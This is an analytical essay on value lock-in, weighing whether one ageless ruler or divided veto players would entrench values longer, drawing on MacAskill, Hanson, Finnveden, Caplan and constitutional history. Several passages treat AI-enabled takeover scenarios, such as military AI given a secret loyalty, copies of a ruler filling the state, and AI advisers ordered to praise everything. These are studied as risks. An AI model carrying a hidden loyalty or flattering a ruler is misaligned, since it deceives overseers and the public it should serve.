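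The same design could also protect something good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except democratic votes or moral reflection. Much of the machinery would be the same as a dictator's, but votes or moral reflection would control it instead of one person.

A ruler can be very stubborn and still not lock in his values for millions of years. If he has a 0.1 per cent chance of abandoning them each year, he has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for a century, a 37 per cent chance for 1,000 years, and less than a 0.01 per cent chance for 10,000 years. For him to have a 95 per cent chance of keeping them for a million years, his yearly chance of abandoning them would have to be about one in 20 million.

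These figures assume that he never becomes more settled in his values. If his yearly chance of changing them instead halved every century, he would have about an 82 per cent chance of never changing them. Whether a ruler becomes more settled in his values over time therefore matters more than how firmly he holds them when he takes power.

### How often do rulers change their minds?

Rulers often change a policy without changing what they value, as Khomeini did when he accepted a ceasefire and Touré did when he let small traders work again.

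Clear changes of values are harder to find. The best-known example is probably Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC. In his inscriptions, he expresses remorse for the deaths he caused when he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, and says he now wants to conquer by moral example. He seems to have changed his mind at the height of his power, when nobody was forcing him to. But this is his own account, and he did not give up control of Kalinga.

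Age can also change what a ruler does without changing his values. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, models a ruler who must spread the economy's resources over the rest of his reign. In the model, the economy grows more slowly when he expects death or loss of power to end his reign sooner, and the data support this prediction. A ruler of 80 may therefore neglect investments he would have made at 50.

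Surveys that follow ordinary adults for decades generally find that their broad political outlook changes slowly. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas win when older scientists die, not when they change their minds. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the evidence for this mixed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, because some scientific revolutions spread without any change of personnel while others spread as one generation replaced another. He also doubted that northern European societies, where people live long lives, were unusually resistant to new ideas.

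Scientists are probably easier to persuade than rulers. If a scientist clings to a failed theory, colleagues will say so in print, and the scientist may lose funding or students. A sole ruler has no such colleagues unless he chooses to have them. The northern European comparison is also weak evidence about him, because voters in those countries can replace the people in power even when nobody in power changes their mind.

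### Good advice and hard arguments

Rulers may fail to change their minds because their advisers mislead them. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models mathematically how distorted information harms a dictatorship. In the model, a dictator who wants to rule for long while doing less damage has to let competent people who know the real situation govern, let advisers take back what they have said without punishment, and keep listening to people who disagree with one another. If he can't do all this, the model implies that he should leave office about as soon as a democratic leader with a term limit. The paper concludes that all realistic autocracies are inherently unstable.

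That conclusion is too strong to draw from a model, particularly since some autocracies have lasted for generations. But the three conditions are a useful list of what a ruler would need to discover his mistakes, and AI might make them easier to meet. An AI adviser has no career to protect and can withdraw a mistaken forecast without risking prison. The ruler could also consult several systems with different views. This all assumes he wants honest advice, but he could just as easily order AI advisers that praise everything he does.

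Honest advice is more likely to change a ruler's policies than his values. It might lead him to change a bread subsidy, but he would give up the aim of keeping bread cheap only if somebody persuaded him that something else mattered more.

MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against critics. He thinks dictators are less likely than other people to face that kind of argument, because they feel no pressure to defend their views and never have to meet anyone who disagrees with them.

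A sole ruler might still decide to reflect on his values. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a little reflection could convince powerful people that they need much more. A ruler who spent a month questioning his values might find enough doubts to spend another year on them. This seems possible, though the people most likely to begin are those who already suspect they could be wrong.

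Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that everyone who reflects for long enough would reach similar conclusions about what to value, for example because there are moral truths to discover. It would then matter much less which reflective person took power. But a ruler could avoid this convergence by refusing to reflect, and an institution determined to keep its original values might even halt progress in philosophy.

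New technology can change people's values even if they don't set out to reconsider them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that printing helped Protestantism spread. They expect technology to change values less once one group dominates the world, because rivals with different values could no longer use an invention to overtake it. The effect would disappear if people had already invented every major technology.

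### When the ruler dies

A dictator's values have often lost their hold on a country when he died. The economist Bryan Caplan emphasised this in extracts from his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), published by Econlib (2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries.

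Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers face a dilemma in choosing successors. If future leaders learn about the outside world, they may see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and lose faith in the system. If the regime isolates them, the country will fall behind its rivals. A reader on Econlib summarised his view as describing a "loss of nerve" that began after Stalin and ended with Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan therefore regards any technology that solves the succession problem as a great danger. He also worries about moves towards world government, which would remove the outside examples.

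Other evidence seems to suggest that a dictator's death changes little. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In their article *When Dictators Die* (2016), they expect the deaths of today's ageing dictators to leave most autocracies in place.

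These findings are compatible with Caplan's, because a regime can survive while its leaders' values change. The Communist Party still governed the Soviet Union a year after Stalin's death and China a year after Mao's, so both count as stable. But a year is too short to show what a successor will do. Deng did not become China's dominant leader until the end of 1978, more than two years after Mao's death. Jones and Olken found that economic growth often shifted after an autocrat's death, which also suggests that successors make a difference even when the regime lasts.

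If the ageing of dictators brings change, there may be more change in the coming years. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers whether dictators are older because better medicine keeps them alive longer or because they have become better at keeping power. The second explanation would be more worrying for lock-in, since it would mean that more dictators were leaving office by dying and fewer through coups.

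*Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective*, a review of research on government by the elderly, finds that those who choose leaders in autocracies tend to pick ageing ones for strategic reasons. An ambitious minister can wait for a leader of 75 to die. If leaders stopped ageing, waiting would no longer work, and the minister would have more reason to plan a coup.

### What if rulers stopped ageing?

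Caplan and Sandberg disagree about how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. Sandberg estimated that an end to ageing would add only about four years to the most authoritarian leaders' average of about 12 years in power.

Sandberg analysed a database of political leaders with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age affect the risk of an event at each moment. A new dictator has a high risk of losing power because he still has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

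In 2023, Finnveden and colleagues described the analysis as forthcoming, but it doesn't seem to have been published. Other researchers therefore can't check which leaders the analysis included or how uncertain the estimate is. The four years is best treated as a rough figure from an interview.

An average can also hide a few very long reigns. If 98 dictators out of 100 gained nothing from living longer and the other two gained 200 years each, the average gain would still be four years. Caplan's claim is about Stalin, who had already killed or imprisoned most of his potential rivals. For Stalin to have had an 80 per cent chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018, his risk of losing power would have had to average about 0.3 per cent a year, compared with about 6 per cent for a dictator whose reign lasts 16 years on average. Stalin was safer than most dictators, but it is hard to believe that he was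 almost twenty times safer.

Sandberg's estimate would not apply to a ruler with automated enforcement, because ending ageing adds little to a reign only when something else is likely to end it first. Suppose a ruler has a 2 per cent chance of dying from ageing each year. The table shows his average reign if his yearly risk of losing power in any other way, such as a coup, were 6 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

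| Risk from coups and other causes | Average reign if he ages | Average reign if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent a year | 12.5 years | 17 years |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 48 years | 1,000 years |

These risks are invented and real ones don't stay constant, but the top row roughly matches Sandberg's result. Ending ageing adds about four years to a reign when coups are common and about 950 years when they are rare. If automated enforcement protected rulers from their colleagues, ageing would become the main limit on their reigns, and Caplan's worry about succession would be much more serious than Sandberg's figure suggests.

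### Copies, heirs and fixed minds

Advanced AI might remove the limit. MacAskill expects it to speed up medical research so much that people could stop ageing. He also imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

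Like identical AI systems, copies of Stalin would count as one veto player, but they might disagree about who should be in charge. Each would share his love of power and suspicion of colleagues, and would know that the others did too. They would also begin to differ as they had different experiences. A ruler might do better to build assistants that shared his political aims but had no wish to rule.

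Succession would be less of a problem if the ruler could design his heir. MacAskill points out that parents have never been able to pass on their values exactly, but developers may be able to choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps one day those of children. A dictator could create a population that sincerely supported him. He would then not need to watch his citizens, and he would face no public discontent that might make him reconsider.

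A ruler who lived for centuries might still change. Sandberg suggested to Wiblin and Harris that a human brain may eventually run out of room and start to forget, although nobody seems to have reached that limit. A 500-year-old ruler might no longer remember why he had wanted a policy, and his values could drift without anyone persuading him.

He could prevent this if he learned to choose precisely what to believe and want, an ability MacAskill calls strong self-modification. A digital person might do it by editing the code or neural network that stores their mind, and people with biological brains might eventually do it too. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. Someone could also adopt a self-preserving preference, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep having that wish.

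A ruler who is certain to stay in power has no need to entrench his policies, but he may fear his future self as much as other rulers fear their successors. If he believes that abandoning the revolution would be a terrible mistake, he has a reason to make sure he never wants to. Once he has done so, the definitions of lock-in no longer conflict in his case, because change is very unlikely and it is hard to say that he is still able to choose it.

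He might also make his values permanent after changing them many times, since he only has to do it once. Suppose that each year he has a 0.2 per cent chance of adopting new values and a 0.1 per cent chance of making his current ones permanent. He will probably change his values before he makes any permanent, but after 5,000 years there is a 99 per cent chance that some set of values has become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if a society has a constant chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one.

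A ruler would take a risk by fixing his beliefs about facts. If he made himself certain that collective farms always produce good harvests, he couldn't respond to a famine. Fixing only his ultimate aims would be safer, if he could separate them from his beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions, so separating the two might be difficult.

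### Ten years, then twenty

MacAskill uses the phrase *lock-in escape velocity* for a process in which short periods of secure power lead to longer ones, so a ruler doesn't have to plan for a million years at the start. He imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and those twenty to secure another forty. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

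Leaders can have a good chance of keeping power forever only if their risk of losing it falls fast enough from one period to the next. If each period is twice as long as the last but their chance of surviving it stays at 90 per cent, they will almost certainly lose power eventually. They have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which cover about 10,000 years. But if their risk of losing power halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it.

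A ruler might have good reasons to start entrenching his power. Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring wars and shifts of power much more quickly, so he might need far more stability just to last his natural lifespan. Once he had set up surveillance and checks on every important AI system, extending his security further might take few additional resources. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could live indefinitely would gain more from keeping power. His AI advisers could tell him how to keep it. He might also think it reckless to leave the future to people who could turn out to be fascists.

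The ruler might also lock in more over time, protecting at first only his own position, later a few laws, and finally his values. Finnveden and colleagues add that lock-in might not happen at any single moment.

MacAskill hopes the same process could work in favour of reflection. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he suggests that a leading country could pause AI development for a month and then decide whether it needed longer. Alternatively, representatives of every country could spend a month writing a constitution that lasted a year, and then negotiate again.

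Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's essay, points out that the leaders in the first example want to keep power throughout, so it is easy to see why each period leads to a longer one. But people who are reflecting may change what they want, including whether they want to keep reflecting. He also notes that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself be a gradual form of lock-in.

His objection also applies to a sole ruler. MacAskill's example shows how a ruler could stop other people from replacing him, but not how he would keep the same values. Even if his position is secure for 1,000 years, he could change his mind during that time. Value lock-in needs both a secure ruler and settled values, and a long reign helps settle his values only if he becomes more fixed in his views or chooses to fix them.

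### Would the ruler be worse than average?

If one person's values could last so long, it matters a lot whose they are. MacAskill argues that people who seize power over the world are more likely than others to have "dark tetrad" traits, which are sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). He thinks they are more likely than the average person to do something terrible, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment.

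The opposing argument is that AI could change what it takes to seize power. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre rivals and dominate other people for years. Someone who used AI might need those skills less and technical understanding more, so it isn't obvious that their values would be worse than average. The average person's values may not be very good. A fair comparison would set a dictator against the realistic alternative, a group of ordinary people with their own prejudices, rather than against an ideal ruler.

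There is a similar dispute about moral progress. MacAskill expects it to suffer if people no longer have to defend their views in public. But very persuasive AI might ruin public debate even in a democracy. A wise ruler could also use AI to look for flaws in his own values, though a political system that depends on one person's wisdom has no remedy if that person is unwise.

MacAskill seems right that the ruler is more likely than the average person to be cruel or ruthless. AI might make it easier to take over a country, but whoever did it would still have to want to rule everyone else and be willing to break the law or betray people. A company executive who gave military AI a secret loyalty would have to deceive colleagues, customers and the state. Somebody who inherited power or received it in an emergency might be closer to the average person.

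Even strong selection for cruelty wouldn't make a sadistic ruler likely. Suppose one person in 100 is dangerously cruel, and such people are 20 times as likely as others to seize power. About 17 per cent of those who seize it would then be dangerously cruel, which is still a frightening risk to take with a whole society.

The cruelty of past dictators is uncertain evidence about their personalities, since many of them purged colleagues who could have overthrown them. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to do this, but nobody could stop him from being cruel for pleasure.

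A ruler's traits also affect how much of society he would lock in. Someone who mainly wants wealth and luxury may not care which religion people follow or how they educate their children, so those things could keep changing. A sincere ideologue might be kinder and more honest, but he might also have firm views on all these matters and be much more willing to make his own views permanent.

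## Does concentrated authority make value lock-in likelier than divided authority?

Vetoes make it harder to adopt a terrible policy, but also harder to abolish one. Suppose one politician in ten favours slavery and the other nine oppose it. In a country without slavery, a sole ruler picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of introducing it. Five veto players picked independently have a one in 100,000 chance, because all five would have to favour it. In a country that already has slavery, the sole ruler has a 90 per cent chance of abolishing it, while the five veto players have only a 59 per cent chance, because any one of them can block abolition.

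Which danger is worse depends on how good the present laws are, and people have often been wrong about that. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends acting as if we had almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like. If he is right, it would be reckless either to let one person settle the future or to make today's laws nearly impossible to change.

### One person's values

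One-man rule removes the critics who might correct a ruler. Less obviously, it also loses the benefits of trade between people with different moral views, which MacAskill describes in his essay on path dependence for Forethought.

Tsebelis's model leaves out deals in which groups trade support on one issue for concessions on another, but these could matter a great deal here. Suppose ten equally powerful groups govern together and only one of them cares about farm animals. The other nine slightly prefer cheap meat. The one group can offer its support on taxes or schools, and will probably get better treatment for the animals in return. If one of the ten groups, chosen at random, ruled alone, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the animals got nothing.

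Sharing power doesn't guarantee careful thought about values, though. A commenter on *How to make the future better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more worried that philosophical progress would go wrong in a decentralised, competitive world. Groups that have to keep up with their rivals may have little time to ask whether their aims are good, while a secure ruler would have the time but might never use it.

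### Amending the United States Constitution

An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, which is now 38 of 50. Any 13 states can therefore block one, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 per cent of the population. The Constitution has gained 27 amendments since 1789, ten of them together in 1791. The latest took effect in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789. Congress has not proposed a successful amendment since 1971.

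Slavery shows how much such a rule can protect. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed it, far more than were needed to block an amendment. If those 15 states had all kept slavery and continued to vote for it, they could still block abolition today. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 only after a civil war, and the defeated states ratified it under pressure from the federal government.

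Russia's tsars had far fewer people to persuade. Alexander II freed the serfs by decree in 1861, but Catherine the Great had also used a decree to extend serfdom to much of Ukraine in 1783.

Equal representation in the Senate is harder to change than almost any other part of the US Constitution, because no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. Each of the 50 states is therefore a veto player on this matter. California has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators.

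Researchers disagree about how much amendment rules matter in general. Some recent studies concluded that they make no difference. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, attributes this finding to the studies' variables and methods, and offers a new index of rigidity for 94 democracies based on veto players. Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, points out that some constitutions that seem hard to amend change regularly, while others that are easy to amend seldom do. He attributes part of the difference to how the party system interacts with the voting rule. If one party controls every body that must approve an amendment, even a demanding rule may not prevent change.

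Countries can also abolish the vetoes themselves. Ganghof and Eppner note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden got rid of institutional veto players, while Australia and Germany have kept theirs.

### A century of successors

In the earlier example of turnover, the tax rate started at 50, and successors whose ideal rates could be anywhere from 0 to 100 replaced all the veto players at once. If this happens every 20 years, there are five replacements in a century and 50 in 1,000 years.

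| Who must agree | Chance of at least one change in 100 years | Chance in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, replaced every 20 years | 100% | 100% |
| Two veto players, replaced every 20 years | 97% | over 99% |
| Three veto players, replaced every 20 years | 76% | over 99% |
| Five veto players, replaced every 20 years | 28% | 96% |
| One ruler who is never replaced and never changes his mind | 0% | 0% |

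With five veto players, each replacement has a 1 in 16 chance of producing a group that can agree on a change. The chance that none of the five replacements does so is (15/16)⁵, or about 72 per cent, so the chance of at least one change is about 28 per cent.

One-man rule is therefore either the least or the most stable arrangement in the table, depending on whether the ruler is ever replaced or changes his mind. If there were a 1 in 310 chance of either happening each year, his policy would be about as likely to last a century as one protected by five veto players.

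If successors' views were independent, vetoes could protect a policy for far longer. With 21 veto players, a rate of 50 would have about a 95 per cent chance of lasting a million years, even though all 21 would be replaced 50,000 times. But successors grow up in the same society and hear the same arguments. If 99 per cent of the people from whom they came accepted a new moral idea, there would be an 81 per cent chance that all 21 accepted it. Deadlock protects a policy while people disagree about how to change it, but a ruler who never changes his mind can keep one that everyone else has come to reject.

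Several people could also lock in a policy if none of them ever left office. Five ageless senators with opposed and settled views would keep a rate of 50 as reliably as an ageless dictator. But concentrated authority makes low turnover easier to arrange, because a ruler who can change any rule can abolish the rules that would remove him. In 2018 China's legislature ended the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. An American president who wanted to end the limit of two elected terms would need 38 states to ratify an amendment, under the same three-quarters rule that once protected slavery.

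### Old laws and new values

A policy can survive the whole century under five veto players without reflecting anyone's current values. By then the veto players have all been replaced five times, and the current ones may all dislike the rate of 50 but keep it because some want 30 and others want 70. The values of the people in power can still change, so this isn't value lock-in. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of a particular regime.

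American law on sex discrimination shows that values and law can change even when a constitutional amendment fails. Congress proposed an Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, but only 35 states had ratified it when the extended deadline passed in 1982, three short of the number required. Public opinion kept changing anyway. In 1971 the Supreme Court had begun to strike down statutes that treated men and women differently, and Congress and the states passed new laws against sex discrimination. Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, rejects the argument that judges' interpretations supersede amendments, but in this case they seem to have achieved at least part of what the amendment would have done.

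A sole ruler can keep changing the law to preserve the same outcome, as when a ruler repeatedly adjusts the bread subsidy to hold the price of bread steady. Someone who counted only changes in the law would think his country more open to change than one with divided authority.

Deadlock could still lead to value lock-in indirectly. Laws affect what people value, most obviously through schools, so a school law that nobody can repeal may keep producing citizens who approve of it. A blocked system may also drive people to more drastic remedies. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* describes three increasingly difficult levels of political change: a new policy, an amendment, and a new constitution. People turn to a harder level only when the easier one has proved inadequate. People who can neither pass a law nor amend the constitution may welcome a leader who promises to set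 aside both the laws and the constitution. A legislature that can't agree on any law about military AI might also leave a general or a company free to take control of it.

Over a few decades, it is hard to say in general whether one ruler or many veto players will keep a policy longer. Over thousands of years, concentrated authority looks more likely to lock in values, if the ruler can avoid being replaced. Divided authority mainly preserves laws, and only while the veto players disagree.

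### Would preventing lock-in cause it?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's remedies could bring about the outcome they are meant to prevent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson says that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses all others. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition continues until the "fittest" values, those that spread best, are the most common.

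Hanson doubts the takeover story. He argues that immortality doesn't bring stable values, because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change what they value. Software is also immortal, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality doesn't bring power over others, since bacteria compete fiercely even though biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal. Hanson concludes that MacAskill must be relying on a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which one AI system quickly outgrows all of humanity, and he thinks this unlikely.

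He is right that a long life isn't enough to lock in values. But firms and cities are a poor comparison for an ageless ruler, since their values change partly because their members do. The case in *AGI and Lock-in*, also from Forethought, relies on both immortality and repeated checks against a stored original, which no firm has ever had.

Nor does lock-in require a single AI system to take over suddenly. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, had already answered an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog, that competition between societies would keep the world changing. He suggests three ways in which military competition might end:

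- Whoever first automates scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months.
- The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

The last two would leave many independent rulers, each secure in his own territory. Authority would be divided in that nobody ruled everyone, but no ruler would need another's consent. Under veto player theory, each territory would be a separate case of one-man rule, and each ruler could lock in different values. This is probably better than one ruler for the whole world, because some rulers might choose good values, but people in the other territories would not benefit.

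Karnofsky also doubts that competition would keep the future open. If competition continued without limit, the hardest-working and most aggressive beings might fill most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone had wanted. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which the future remains unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way.

In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. He accepts that this involves a "lock-in paradox", since we would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

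Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could also lock in everyone's values. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but guesses that a central regulator would do so much faster. He thinks MacAskill doesn't even consider this risk.

MacAskill partly addresses the criticism in later essays. He now says that worldwide institutions could be more persistent even without a dictator, because they would face no outside competition. He also sees a strong risk that a single international project to develop AI would create one extremely powerful body. He would reduce that risk by dividing power within the body, for example between several democratic countries. This would make it harder for the body to adopt new restrictions, but also harder for anyone to remove existing ones.

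### Who could end the long reflection?

Hanson had made a similar argument in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) about the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Its supporters have suggested lengths from a few centuries to a million years. Hanson argues that only a world government could prevent irreversible change for so long, and that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end, and it might go on forever.

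Suppose 30 governments must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all do is only 4 per cent. If the reflection instead ended unless all 30 voted to extend it, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of voting to extend it, it would end 96 per cent of the time. Hanson's worry therefore depends heavily on what happens when the governments don't all agree.

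One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that an endless reflection was a worrying possibility but preferred it to extinction, or to economic pressure giving people terrible values. The commenter added that most human societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little, so people may cope with a static world better than Hanson supposes. Another thought the dispute was really about values, because Hanson has no strong wish to steer the distant future by present-day standards. A third said the reflection might come too late to matter, since people may have to settle the most important questions about AI within a century or two.

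The first reply is reasonable if those really are the alternatives, but it doesn't answer the point about vetoes. The designers of a long reflection could deal with that point by giving the reflection an expiry date.

Hanson has since extended his worry to *futarchy*, a form of government he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments, but in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that weak government may be a big reason societies have competed so much and kept adapting. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while keeping its residents happy, which might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. This could happen without a dictator, since the voters could have chosen the goal together.

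### Keeping autocrats out

In a passage from his book quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says he would rather remove the risk of value lock-in altogether than choose which values to lock in. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he lists ways to keep society's options open, though he expects many of them to be misguided or even harmful.

One proposal for preventing autocracy once AI can do everything that people can is for democracies to have several branches of government oversee military AI and to give every citizen access to excellent AI advice. If the branches can refuse consent, shared oversight preserves vetoes that automation might otherwise remove. It also preserves turnover in leadership, because no leader can cancel an election alone.

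He proposes hard-to-censor communication tools for existing autocracies. These tools make it easier for opponents to organise, which increases the chance that the ruler loses power, although they give nobody a formal veto.

He also wants to stop any one country from dominating the world. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each provide an essential part of the supply chain for advanced chips, and could use this to bargain with whoever leads in AI. As long as nobody else can provide those parts, each country has something close to a veto over the leader's plans.

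Some of these aims conflict. Helping democracies develop AI faster might stop an autocracy from dominating the world, but it could make one democracy dominant instead. MacAskill thinks that even a democratic country could well become autocratic once its economy and army no longer needed human labour.

### Laws that expire

MacAskill's proposal for explicitly temporary commitments addresses entrenchment more directly. Major new laws and institutions would lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed them. If AI made society change much faster, the period could be measured in computation instead of years.

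His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

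Even with the same number of veto players, an expiry date lets any one of them end a policy, rather than only block changes to it. Suppose the tax of 50 falls to zero every 20 years unless all five veto players renew it unchanged. A successor prefers 50 to zero only if his ideal rate is above 25, and the probability of that is 75 per cent. All five successors will therefore renew the tax only 24 per cent of the time, whereas a permanent tax of 50 would survive the same replacement 94 per cent of the time. A single veto player could end slavery or freedom of speech by refusing to renew it.

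Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He took the figure from mortality tables, which suggested that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. Madison replied that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government if it failed to renew the constitution in time.

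Fourteen American states use a gentler version. They must regularly ask voters whether to hold a constitutional convention, and the old constitution stays in force if the answer is no. New York asks every 20 years, and its voters refused in 1997 and 2017. This stops the legislature from blocking the question, without letting one veto player destroy the constitution.

Jefferson's calculation shows that renewal rules give new people a say but need something else to provide turnover, such as limits on how long anyone can hold power. If nobody aged, the same voters could renew the same constitution every 19 years, and an ageless dictator could renew his own laws whenever they expired.

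The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. When an emergency power lapses, authority returns to several people, but a ruler is free to do as he likes once a limit on him lapses, and the limit would no longer protect anyone even if his machines had enforced it. So it seems safer to put expiry dates on grants of power than on the rules that restrict them, and to require several people's consent to remove those dates.

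Even when authority is divided, the people who could refuse must be willing to do so. Roman dictators traditionally held office for no more than six months, but in 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life. Some senators killed him within weeks, which would have been much harder if machines had guarded him.
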